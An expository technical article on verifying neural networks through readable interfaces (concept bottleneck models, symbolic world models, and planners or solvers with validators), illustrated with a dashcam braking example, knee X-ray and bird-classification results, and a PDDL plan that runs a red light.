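# Concept bottlenecks and symbolic layers as boundaries for verifying neural networks

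## Modules, contracts and what a neural network lacks

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, rather than test runs, to show that a program has a stated property. Engineers usually verify ordinary software by splitting the program into components, proving something about each one and combining the results. A neural network has much less of the structure this method needs. It is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training, and nobody wrote down what the intermediate values stand for.

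Some researchers therefore build networks with an interface that people can read. The network may predict named concepts such as "red light present" before its answer, pass its output to a planner, a solver or an ordinary program, or end in a layer that enforces a rule. An engineer can write down what one side of the interface may assume and what the other must deliver, then try to prove separately that each side meets its specification. Researchers disagree about how useful these proofs are, mostly because a proof about a value named "red light present" applies to actual red lights only to the extent that the value tracks them.

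### Proving software in parts

Proofs of programs have come in pieces from the start. In 1949 Alan Turing proved a small factorial routine correct by taking it one instruction at a time, proving a lemma about each and joining the lemmas together, as Albarghouthi recounts in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). His textbook writes such statements as a precondition, a piece of code and a postcondition:

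{ x ≤ 0.1 }  r ← x + 1  { r ≤ 1 }

This means that for every x of at most 0.1, the result r is at most 1. The statement is false, and x = 0.1 is a counterexample because it gives r = 1.1.

A contract does for a whole component what those two conditions do for a line of code. It pairs an assumption A about what the component receives with a guarantee G about what it delivers. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, defines a run of the system as satisfying the contract when A implies G. A run in which A fails therefore satisfies the contract whatever the component did, so someone has to check the assumptions too.

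Assume-guarantee reasoning provides that check. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives the simplest rule, in which M1 is one component and M2 is the rest of the system.

1. Prove that M1 guarantees P whenever A holds.
2. Prove that M2 guarantees A, with no assumption of its own.
3. Conclude that M1 and M2 together guarantee P.

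Neither proof depends on the other component's internals. A team can also rewrite M2 without redoing the proof of M1, as long as the new version still guarantees A. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) gives an example from ordinary software in which a toy component provably keeps a safety property, assuming that no resource manager ever aborts. The paper makes this assumption only for demonstration. In a real system, someone would have to prove it about the resource managers or do without it.

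Finding A is the hard part, because it must be strong enough for the first proof to succeed and weak enough for the second. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the search as typically difficult manual work, though researchers have partly automated it for some classes of system. Circular rules use each component's guarantee as the other's assumption, so they need an inductive argument (over time steps, for instance) to avoid proving false claims.

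### A dashcam and a braking rule

Suppose a network computes two values from each image taken by a car's dashboard camera: *red*, which should be 1 when there is a red light, and *car*, which should be 1 when there is a car in front. The rule is to brake if either value is 1.

The assume-guarantee rule applies here. P is the requirement that the car brakes whenever the scene contains a red light or a car in front. M1 is the braking rule. A is the assumption that *red* = 1 whenever the scene contains a red light and *car* = 1 whenever it contains a car in front. The proof about M1 is short. If there is a red light, then *red* = 1 by A, so M1 makes the car brake. The same argument works for a car in front.

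The remaining step is to prove that M2, the network, guarantees A. But a network that outputs 1 for both values on every image would satisfy A even though the car would never move, so a usable contract also needs a guarantee against false alarms. The larger problem is that A is stated in terms of the scene, while the network receives only pixels. To prove anything about "images that show a red light", a verifier needs that phrase expressed as a mathematical condition on pixel values.

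### No place to write the contract

Nobody has such a condition. Albarghouthi, using the example of recognising cats, says people use deep learning for these tasks because they cannot define them mathematically.

Păsăreanu and colleagues encountered this problem in an example similar to the dashcam one. They required the car's velocity to reach zero within three seconds if the traffic light is red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle is easy to write: if the network outputs "red", the car stops within three seconds. The matching contract for the network would begin "if the image is red", but they had no formula for that condition. Listing all the red images is infeasible, because a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power 1,800,000 values.

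Instead, they clustered training inputs that share a label and had a solver check that every input within some distance of a cluster's centre gets the same label as the centre. They ran this on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, and proved 177 regions safe, though for 52 of these the proof ruled out only particular wrong labels. There is no guarantee outside the regions, so they propose run-time guards that switch the system to a fail-safe action when an input falls there. This is an honest contract, but for the dashcam it would cover only photographs that closely resemble ones in the training set, not red lights in general.

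Unlike a camera image, the five inputs to each ACAS Xu network are measured quantities such as distance, angle and speed, so an expert can write a real requirement over them. Albarghouthi reproduces one such requirement. If the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's is at most 60, then the network's score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. The system selects the action with the lowest score.

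Over pixels, researchers mostly write robustness properties instead, which state that small changes to a given image leave its label unchanged. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual competition for verification tools in which most of the image benchmarks concern perturbations of particular images. One benchmark avoids this limit by attaching an image generator to the front of the network. The combined network takes a distance and four noise values as input, so the property can require the network to predict roughly the distance used to generate the image. The proof then covers only the images that this generator can produce.

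A verifier can cut a neural network at any layer, bound the numbers that cross it, and apply the assume-guarantee rule to those bounds. This does not help by itself, because a statement like "unit 211 stays between 0.4 and 1.9" has no meaning that a traffic engineer could check against the highway code. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) note that safety requirements for cars and drones concern objects, their positions and how they change over time, and that neither pixels nor hidden features are expressed in those terms.

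### How a verifier checks a network

Once a network has a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs, tools can try to determine whether inputs that meet the precondition always produce outputs that meet the postcondition. Most networks checked this way use ReLU units, which output max(0, z), leaving positive numbers unchanged and turning negative ones into zero.

Exact methods translate the whole network into constraints and pass them to a solver. Each ReLU becomes two cases, "the input z is positive and the output is z" or "z is not positive and the output is 0". Once the case is fixed for every unit, the remaining constraints are linear and can be solved quickly. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. More sophisticated solvers delay splitting into cases as long as possible, but the number of combinations they must check still grows exponentially in the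 worst case.

There is good reason to think that no algorithm will make exact verification fast on every network. The problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method that is fast on every instance. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or d". A ReLU network can encode 3-SAT by representing true as 1 and false as 0. For the example clause, a ReLU with input 1 − a − b − d outputs 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise, so the sum over all clauses is zero exactly when every clause holds. Further ReLUs can detect and rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The network can then output zero exactly when the clauses can all be satisfied, so a verifier that was fast on every such network would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Ladner and colleagues' competition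 includes a benchmark of 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas, mainly because the right answers are known in advance and can be used to find bugs in the tools.

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It computes safe upper and lower limits on each unit's output for a whole set of inputs at once, layer by layer. Albarghouthi works a case with one two-input neuron, max(0, 2x₁ + x₂), where x₁ lies anywhere from 0 to 1 and x₂ anywhere from 2 to 3:

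- The smallest possible sum is 2·0 + 2 = 2.
- The largest possible sum is 2·1 + 3 = 5.
- The ReLU leaves positive numbers alone, so the output lies between 2 and 5.

Two small sums bound the output for infinitely many inputs. With a negative weight, the input's upper limit would go into the lower sum and its lower limit into the upper sum. If the property is that the output never exceeds 6, this proves it.

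Interval arithmetic is weak because it does not track how values relate to each other. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that adds x to −x. The true output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the method adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and gets [−1, 1], so it cannot prove even that the output is at most 0.5. Splitting the input range at 0.5 works here, because the method then gets [−0.5, 0.5] for each half, which proves the property. Branch-and-bound tools do this systematically, splitting the problem into cases and recomputing the bounds until every case is settled or time runs out.

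A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. In theory, an exact solver is both. Plain bound propagation is sound but incomplete. When it fails to prove a property, the property may still be either true or false.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical questions are easier. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, which combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions in the main track. A simple baseline, which searches for counterexamples and then tries bounds without splitting, settled 1,551, though it ran without the graphics processor that the winner used. Even for six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier, Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of 60,000 questions were still open after 1,000 seconds each.

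Tools that are sound in theory can still make mistakes in practice. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Many of the algorithms also assume exact real arithmetic, while the networks run on rounded numbers.

### Where the interface can go

An engineer can put a readable interface into the dashcam system in three different places.

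A concept bottleneck model computes concepts inside the network. A concept encoder g maps the image x to the values *red* and *car*, and a head f maps those values to the braking decision, so the decision is f(g(x)). The model usually learns both parts from images that people have labelled with the concepts.

One boundary lies between the network and symbolic code. The network outputs the concepts *red* and *car*, and an ordinary line of code applies the rule to them. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts with a safety property of the whole system and derives from it the specification that the network must meet. The proof about the network is then about vectors, while the proof about the program is about real-world quantities. The lack of a practical link between the two proofs is called the embedding gap.

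The rule "if there is a red light or a car, brake" can be enforced in the last layer. The network outputs a score for *red*, a score for *car* and a score for braking, and a constraint layer raises the braking score to at least the larger of the other two. Every output then obeys the rule, for any image and any weights, with no assumptions left to verify. But the rule only relates the outputs to each other. If the network misses a red light, it can output "no red light, no car, no braking" and still obey the rule.

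Wherever the interface is placed, its values need precise definitions as well as names. Zheng and colleagues want the interface to specify the vocabulary of objects, the units and coordinates, how long a value holds, and what the component outputs when it cannot determine a value. For example, "red light present" could be read to include or exclude a light for the next lane, or one 300 metres away. If the engineers on each side of the interface read it differently, both can prove their own components correct and the car can still run a red light.

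Whether the decision passes through the interface matters just as much. In a bottleneck it does, because the head receives only the concept values. With an auxiliary output, one branch of the network computes *red* and *car* for a display while another goes straight from the image to the braking decision. The two designs can look identical to a passenger. But if two images produce the same concept values, a bottleneck must give both the same decision, because those values are f's only input, while a network with an auxiliary output can brake for one and not the other.

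The two-line proof that the car brakes when *red* = 1 is about the rule, so it applies to the car only if the rule makes the decision. If the concepts are only an auxiliary output, the display can show "red light" while the car drives on, even when the concept values are accurate, and the component that computes the display still satisfies its contract.

The constraint layer falls between the two designs. The image can still influence the braking score directly, so the concepts do not determine the decision, but a high score for *red* forces a high score for braking. An engineer can get a similar effect from an auxiliary output by adding a small program that applies the brakes whenever the displayed value of *red* is 1. The guarantee then depends on that program, which is short enough to verify, and holds whatever the other branch of the network does.

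## The case for putting named concepts inside the network

In the dashcam system, a concept bottleneck model would make the braking decision depend only on the concepts *red* and *car*. An engineer could then write requirements for the decision in the highway code's terms and prove that the head meets them, without having to specify mathematically what a red light looks like in pixels.

By 2009 researchers had built such models for recognising faces and animals, but end-to-end networks, which learn to map inputs directly to answers, soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the idea with a simple way to convert an existing network. The method resizes one layer to have one unit per concept, and adds a training penalty for each unit that differs from its concept label. People need to supply concept labels only for training.

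### Three ways to train the two parts

The encoder g and the head f learn from examples, each consisting of an image x, the true values c of its k concepts and the right answer y. Let L_C measure the error in the concept values, added up over all k concepts, and L_Y the error in the answer. Koh and colleagues compare three schemes, with each sum running over the training examples:

- Independent training chooses g to minimise Σ L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, chooses f to minimise Σ L_Y(f(c), y).
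- Sequential training chooses g in the same way, freezes it, and then chooses f to minimise Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training chooses f and g together to minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)].

The number λ sets how much concept errors count relative to errors in the answer. Joint training approaches ordinary end-to-end training as λ approaches 0, and sequential training as λ grows very large.

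Independent training is the closest match to assume-guarantee reasoning. The concept labels act as the specification, and each part learns from them separately. If the car gets a new camera, engineers can retrain the encoder g and keep the head f, so every proof about f still stands. However, f learns from true concept values and then runs on predicted ones, which contain mistakes. Sequential training lets f adapt to those mistakes. Joint training also lets g shift the concept values in whatever way helps the answer, so they may carry information that their names don't suggest. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, argue that independent training with concepts rounded to 0 or 1 rules out this extra information by definition.

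### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested all three schemes on two tasks. In the first, the model graded knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 X-ray observations from 4,172 patients. The ten concepts described bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space at particular places in the knee. The head was a small three-layer network. In the second task, the model picked one of 200 bird species from a photograph. The dataset had 11,788 photographs and 112 yes-or-no concepts describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. The head was linear, so it computed one weighted sum of the concept values for each species.

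The table gives errors on held-out data. For X-rays these are root mean square errors, roughly the typical size of a miss.

| Model | X-ray grade | Bird species | X-ray concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |
| End-to-end with concepts as auxiliary outputs | 0.425 | 16.2% | – | – |

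The end-to-end network has no concept layer, so the researchers measured its concept errors by training a linear predictor on its internal values afterwards. That predictor did much worse than the bottlenecks, which is a good argument for building concepts in from the start when the goal is to state contracts over them.

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase error, and the sequential model matched the end-to-end network with about a quarter of the training data. On birds, the bottleneck raised species error by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by 6.5 with independent training, the scheme that suits contracts best. The network with auxiliary outputs had the lowest species error, but changing a displayed concept in that network has no effect on its answer.

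Both tasks also suit the method. Radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. Crowdworkers' labels for the birds were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every training photograph of that species the same labels. Driving may suit the method reasonably well too, since traffic law already refers to lights, vehicles and pedestrians, but many tasks have no agreed list of concepts.

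The concept error rates on birds should be compared with a baseline of about 10%, which a model would get by always answering "absent", because only about one attribute in ten is present. An error rate of 3.4% also means that nearly four of the 112 attributes are wrong per photograph on average, so a proof about the head that assumes all 112 values are right would often not apply.

Koh and colleagues also dropped eight of the eighteen X-ray concepts, including cysts, because at least 95% of the images showed no sign of them and the model could not learn them accurately. This is awkward for verification because safety requirements often concern rare things, and a contract cannot cover a concept that the interface leaves out.

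Concept bottlenecks also coped better than an end-to-end network when image backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each training bird onto a type of background specific to its species, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The end-to-end network's error rose to 62.7%, against 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks. Many species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wings" appeared against many backgrounds during training and was harder to confuse with any one of them. The bottlenecks still got about half the birds wrong, and their error in predicting concepts roughly doubled to 7%. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same protection.

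### Correcting a concept by hand

A person who can see that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can change that value and let the head recompute the grade. To estimate the benefit, Koh and colleagues simulated the person by replacing the predicted value with the true label. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also improved substantially, but this took corrections to several groups of concepts, partly because the simulation chose the groups at random. These estimates are optimistic because real people would sometimes get the concepts wrong, and Koh and colleagues say that showing a real benefit for radiologists would take more careful human studies.

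The corrections matter for contracts because they test whether the head responds properly to true concept values. The independent model did best once all ten X-ray concepts were correct, as expected, since its head learned from true values. A joint model with a low λ of 0.01 failed the test, because its grades got slightly worse when the true values replaced its own. A contract that describes that model's concept values by their names would therefore misdescribe how the head uses them.

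Replacing the three-layer X-ray head with a linear one made corrections less effective, even though accuracy before correction was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. The result is inconvenient because linear heads are the easiest to verify.

### Checking every combination of concepts

With k hard (yes-or-no) concepts, the head has only 2ᵏ possible inputs. The dashcam's two concepts give four inputs, and ten concepts would give 1,024. A computer can run the head on every input and check the property each time. If the property always holds, this is a complete proof about the head, whatever kind of function it is.

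112 binary concepts have 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³, combinations, which is too many to test one by one. If the head is a logical formula, a SAT solver can search for a combination that satisfies the formula but breaks the property. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every combination. If it finds one, the counterexample is a list of named concepts that a domain expert can read. The search still takes exponential time in the worst case because 3-SAT is hard.

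Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, built a head for this kind of check. It learns a list of rules, each requiring some concepts to be true and others to be false. A neural network selects one rule for each image, and ordinary logic evaluates it on the concept values. Suppose there are two rules, "c₁" and "c₁ and not c₂", and let s₁ and s₂ record which one the network selects. The head becomes

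exactly one of s₁, s₂ is true, and y ⇔ (s₁ ∧ c₁) ∨ (s₂ ∧ c₁ ∧ ¬c₂)

A solver can prove from this that a positive answer y requires c₁, because both rules require it. It can't prove that y requires c₂ to be false, because selecting the first rule when both concepts are true gives a counterexample.

Debot and colleagues proved that the head of a celebrity-photograph model never predicts wavy hair when the concept "bald" is true, by checking every assignment of values to the model's twelve concepts. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) describes a related design in which rules also predict some concepts from others. With that design, an engineer could check that "black wings" excludes both "white wings" and the answer "pigeon".

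However, the network that selects the rule receives the whole image, so this model has a side channel. Debot and colleagues prove that, with suitable rules, including "always true", the selector can produce any answer regardless of the concepts. The formal check remains valid because it covers every possible selection, but it can prove only what holds under all the rules. If those rules include "always true", no concept is necessary for a positive answer. Two images with identical concepts can also get different answers, which a strict bottleneck would prevent.

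### A linear head with five concepts

A linear head needs no search. Its score is b + w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ, and each concept contributes to the sum separately. If someone knows the values of some concepts and nothing about the others, the lowest possible score is

b + (wⱼcⱼ summed over the known concepts) + (min(0, wⱼ) summed over the unknown ones)

This sum is the lower limit that bound propagation would compute when each unknown concept can range from 0 to 1. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) use it to find the fewest known values that determine an answer.

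Suppose the dashcam has five hard concepts and brakes when this score is above 0, with weights invented for the example:

score = −2 + 7·*red* + 6·*pedestrian* + 4·*car* − 2·*green* − 1·*leaving*

Here *leaving* means that the car in front is pulling away. If *red* = 1 and the other concepts are unknown, the lowest possible score is −2 + 7 − 2 − 1 = 2, so the car brakes in all 16 combinations. If *pedestrian* = 1, the lowest score is 1, so the car always brakes then too. If *car* = 1, the lowest score is −1, so braking is not guaranteed. The counterexample is a car pulling away at a green light, when the engineer may want the car not to brake.

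The same method works for false alarms. If *red*, *pedestrian* and *car* are all 0, the highest possible score is −2, so the vehicle will not brake.

In one frame, *car* = 1 and everything else is 0. With no values known, the lowest possible score is −5. Knowing that *car* = 1 raises it by 4, *green* = 0 by 2, and *leaving* = 0 by 1. Marques-Silva and colleagues' method adds the largest gains first until the total exceeds 5. It stops at 4 + 2 = 6, so "there is a car in front and no green light" is enough to guarantee braking. They prove that this greedy choice always gives a smallest set, and the slowest step is sorting the gains.

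The sums can be too pessimistic. The lowest score for *red* = 1 occurs when green is also present. If red and green can't occur together, the true minimum is 4 rather than 2, but using that fact adds another assumption that the encoder has to meet.

With more than two possible answers, the predicted one must score higher than every other. In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) write one worst-case sum for each alternative, so a classifier head for 200 bird species needs 199 sums. Checking a given set of known concepts is still fast, but finding the smallest set that passes becomes a hard combinatorial problem, because a concept that helps rule out one species may do little to rule out another. Their experiments use unnamed network units as concepts, but the arithmetic is the same for named ones.

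### When the head receives probabilities or scores

Many bottlenecks pass on values other than 0 and 1, such as probabilities. If the dashcam's concept values are probabilities, the unknown concepts are no harder to handle, because a linear score is still lowest when each one is at an end of its range. But a predicted probability is rarely exactly 1, so "if *red* = 1" has to become "if *red* is at least t". The lowest score is then 7t − 5, which is above 0 only if t is more than 5/7 (about 0.714). A display that shows "red light" for anything over 0.5 would show it at 0.6, where the lowest score is −0.8 and the car might not brake.

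The false-alarm guarantee changes too. With *red* and *pedestrian* both at 0.2 and the rest at 0, the score is 0.6 and the car brakes, although the display would show nothing. To rule this out for every combination, *red*, *pedestrian* and *car* must each stay at or below 2/17, or about 0.117. The encoder's contract therefore has to include numerical margins, because being on the right side of 0.5 is no longer enough.

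For a nonlinear head, checking every combination of 0 and 1 proves nothing about the values in between. For example, the function |2c − 1| − 0.5, which two ReLU units can compute, is positive at c = 0 and c = 1 but negative at c = 0.5. The verifier has to use bound propagation or an exact solver over the whole range. This should be far easier than verifying the full network, since the X-ray head had only ten inputs, none of them pixels, and two hidden layers of 50 units.

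Guarantees are harder to obtain when concept scores are unbounded. Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models passed the head raw scores that had not been converted to probabilities. If *green* in the dashcam example can be any number, a value of 50 subtracts 100 from the braking score. Larger values subtract more, so no fixed value of *red* can guarantee braking. In general, a linear head gives no guarantee if an unknown concept has a nonzero weight and no upper or lower limit.

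Limiting the scores to between −4 and 4 makes the worst case finite again, but it is still too large to be useful with the same weights. The absence of a pedestrian can now contribute −24 instead of 0, and *red* would have to exceed 7.7 to guarantee braking, which is more than the maximum of 4. A head trained on such scores would learn different weights, so the engineer would have to redo the calculation.

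Converting the scores to probabilities before they reach the head gives them fixed limits. When Koh and colleagues did this for the joint bird model, species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, though corrections worked better. If the conversion raises error too much, Hoarau and colleagues suggest estimating limits from sampled inputs, which replaces an exact guarantee with a statistical one. For a system that has to brake, 2.5 points of added error seems acceptable in exchange for a provable head, but this result comes from one model on one dataset.

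### From a list of concepts to a model of the scene

Five yes-or-no values can't describe a road with three pedestrians and two sets of lights. Two research agendas from 2026 propose a symbolic world model as a richer interface. It lists objects, their properties and the relations between them.

*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, June 2026) applies this argument to robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. It argues that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is too vague to formalise and that pixels are too low-level, so it proposes assume-guarantee reasoning over objects, relations and trajectories. The paper came out of discussions at an AI conference and contains no experiments or proofs. It calls the idea a promising direction and mostly describes what interfaces built on these concepts "would" provide.

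The October agenda by Zheng and colleagues, which shares several authors with the June one, describes the contract in more detail. Besides the vocabulary and units, Zheng and colleagues want each value to come with a measure of uncertainty, the evidence behind it and the operating conditions in which it should be reliable. For the dashcam, the contract's assumptions might cover image quality, the weather and the maximum delay. Its guarantees might cover how quickly the encoder responds and how well its stated uncertainty matches its actual error rate. If an assumption fails or the uncertainty is too high, the component should report "unknown".

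The labels that Koh and colleagues used for training had no value for "unknown". Radiologists had assessed most of the X-ray concepts only in patients with clear signs of arthritis, and the researchers recorded 0 for everyone else. The bird dataset records which concepts are visible in each photograph, but Koh and colleagues did not use this information in training, so the label included a species' wing colour even when the wing was out of sight. Models trained on such labels learn to give an answer where they should report "unknown".

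An "unknown" value could be useful to the linear head. Suppose the encoder outputs a car in front, no red light, no pedestrian, a car that is not pulling away, and "unknown" for *green*. The score is either 0 or 2, depending on whether the light is green. A cautious rule would brake if any possible value leads to braking, and an engineer could prove that the head follows this rule using the same sums as before.

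Zheng and colleagues state that writing such a contract does not establish that the component meets it. If the encoder leaves a pedestrian out of the world model, the car can hit the pedestrian even when the planner's reasoning is formally correct. Some of the pieces they cite already exist, including verification of a learned emergency-braking controller together with a model of the vehicle. But they say that interfaces carrying their own evidence and assumptions are still a research direction, and they list unsolved problems such as how to combine uncertainty across components and how to show that a translation from network outputs to symbols preserves what matters.

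## The case for handing decisions to a planner or solver

A symbolic world model is close to the input a planner takes. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, and a solver searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. Both are conventional software, and a sound one returns only answers that obey the rules in its input. Some researchers therefore want neural networks to turn an image or a sentence into a formal description of the problem, and a planner or solver to reach the decision from that description by search and logic.

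When a planner or solver does the reasoning, verification doesn't require proving anything about how the network reasons. The interface between the two is a written problem that an engineer can read and a program can check.

### Hard to find, easy to check

A program can check a completed Sudoku grid by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Completing the grid can take a long search, and the worst-case search time of known methods grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Solutions to 3-SAT and many scheduling and routing problems are also quick to check but can be slow to find.

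A position paper from August 2026 builds a general argument on this. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, consider cases where people can specify hard constraints, checking is cheap compared with solving, and violations are costly. They argue that in such cases no answer should reach the user without passing a symbolic check. Their design works as follows:

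1. A network proposes an answer.
2. A checker tests the answer against the constraints and, if it passes, the system returns it. Otherwise the checker lists the violations and the network tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
3. If every attempt fails, a complete solver finds a solution or proves that there is none.

Anything this system returns is either a solution that satisfies the constraints or a proof that no solution exists. This guarantee can be proved in two lines, because the procedure can return in only two ways, and each relies on a sound symbolic program. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the network, which affects only the system's speed.

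The evidence comes mostly from Sudoku. SATNet, a network with a built-in approximation of a constraint solver, solved 98.3% of test puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in, the range it had trained on, but 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34. The best purely neural system in the comparison solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles, using 4,096 samples per puzzle. NeurASP, in which a network reads the digits and a logic solver completes the grid, satisfied the constraints every time.

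Kong and colleagues state that NeurASP's perfect score holds "given perceived inputs". If the network reads a 7 as a 1, the solver may return a correct solution to a different puzzle. The comparison also does little to show that the network is useful. By the paper's figures, a good conventional solver takes about 42 microseconds on the hardest puzzles, while a neural proposal takes about 10 milliseconds, so running the solver alone would be faster for Sudoku. The design makes more sense for problems where the solver is slow and the network is usually right.

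The most serious objection they consider is that larger networks will eventually make the checker unnecessary. They cite GPT-5's score of 33% on a set of difficult Sudoku variants, but OpenAI released that model in August 2025, so the score is weak evidence about current models. Their better reply is that accuracy is an average over many answers. Knowing that a network is right 99.9% of the time doesn't reveal which answers are wrong, so a check on each answer is still useful. For simpler rules, such as linear inequalities, they accept that a constraint layer inside the network is enough.

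The value of the guarantee then depends on what the checker tests. The Sudoku checker in the paper's appendix tests the rows, columns and boxes, but it does not compare the grid with the puzzle's starting digits. A program that returned the same valid grid for every puzzle would pass. This is easy to fix, and the guarantee is still true as stated, because it is only that the answer satisfies the constraints someone wrote down.

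### From a sentence to a plan

Planning has a standard mathematical form, which Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, use to define what a correct translation is. A state is the set of facts that are currently true. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), which must be true before anyone can take it, facts add(a) that it makes true, and facts del(a) that it makes false. Taking action a in state s gives the new state

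γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The problem also has an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing every fact in the goal.

Most planners read these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits them into two files. The domain file contains the actions, with their preconditions and effects. The problem file contains the objects, the initial state and the goal. Writing PDDL takes expertise, so in 2023 Liu and colleagues proposed LLM+P, a system in which a language model does it. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (2024) and *LASP* (2024), another survey, describe how it works. With a validation step added, the process is:

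1. A person describes the task in ordinary language and supplies a domain file.
2. The language model writes the problem file.
3. A planner, such as the widely used Fast Downward, searches for a plan.
4. A validator replays the plan from the initial state. It checks each action's preconditions before applying its effects, and checks the goal at the end.
5. The language model translates the plan back into ordinary language.

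The usual validator is VAL. According to *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), it can report an unmet precondition, an unmet goal or an invalid argument to an action, and a language model can use these reports to correct a plan. The planner also exposes some mistakes in the files. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists undeclared objects, misused predicates and missing initial facts as errors that can make a problem invalid or unsolvable.

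In more ambitious versions, the language model writes the domain file as well, so it also has to get the actions right.

### A valid plan that runs a red light

Suppose a car is waiting at a red light, and a language model has to write both files from the instruction "Cross the junction, but don't set off until the red light has turned green." A correct translation needs two actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
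|---|---|---|---|
| *wait* | at the line, red | green | red |
| *go* | at the line, green | across | at the line |

The initial state is {at the line, red} and the goal is {across}. The car can't *go* yet because "green" is not in the state. After *wait* the state is {at the line, green}, and after *go* it is {across, green}. This contains the goal, so the plan is *wait*, then *go*.

Suppose the model makes one mistake and writes "red" instead of "green" as a precondition of *go*. Both preconditions of *go* are then true in the initial state, so the planner returns the one-step plan *go*, which leads to {across, red}. The validator accepts the plan because the preconditions held and the final state contains the goal, but a car following this plan would drive through a red light.

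The validator would even reject the correct plan, because waiting removes "red", which *go* now requires. The planner also worked correctly, since its one-step plan is the shortest possible. Safety rules often add steps, so a planner that searches for short plans will tend to produce ones that break a rule the translation dropped or reversed.

A validator with the correct domain file would catch the mistake. Researchers can provide one in experiments. For example, *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) uses the validator VAL to check plans against files known to be correct. But an engineer who already had the correct files would not need the language model to write them.

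If an expert writes the domain file, the language model can't get the precondition wrong, but it can still write "green" in the initial state when the light is red. The planner would again return *go*. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) reports errors of this kind in a text game where an agent searches for a coin. When one model, DeepSeek-Flash, used a cautious planning strategy, 96–97% of its failures came from leaving an out-of-date location for the agent in the problem file.

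The contract for the planner and validator can be exact. For any written problem with initial state s₀ and goal g, if they return the plan a₁, …, aₙ, then

pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ and sᵢ = γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) for every i from 1 to n, and g ⊆ sₙ

The plan is correct relative to the written problem, and this needs no assumption about the language model. Concluding that the car crosses legally also requires showing that the written problem matches the road and the instruction. There is no general way to prove this match, because a proof would need a formal definition of what the instruction means, and producing that definition is the language model's task. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which describes a workflow for translating programs and their requirements into a verifier's language, likewise says that the workflow should not count as end-to-end verification, partly because nobody has formally established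 that all the translations are right.

### Letting the language model propose the plan

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) object to using language models only as translators. In their LLM-Modulo framework, the model suggests a complete plan and external critics, such as a plan validator, check it. If a critic finds a fault, the model gets the criticism and tries again. The language model does the hard work of searching for a plan, and conventional software does the easier job of checking it. The framework is sound if the critics are. It is complete only if the model eventually suggests a plan that works, whereas a complete planner will find one if it exists, given enough time.

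Kambhampati and colleagues wanted external critics because the language models of the time planned badly. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were executable and reached the goal. Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of block-stacking problems. It solved none of 600 when the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, which makes no difference to a planner.

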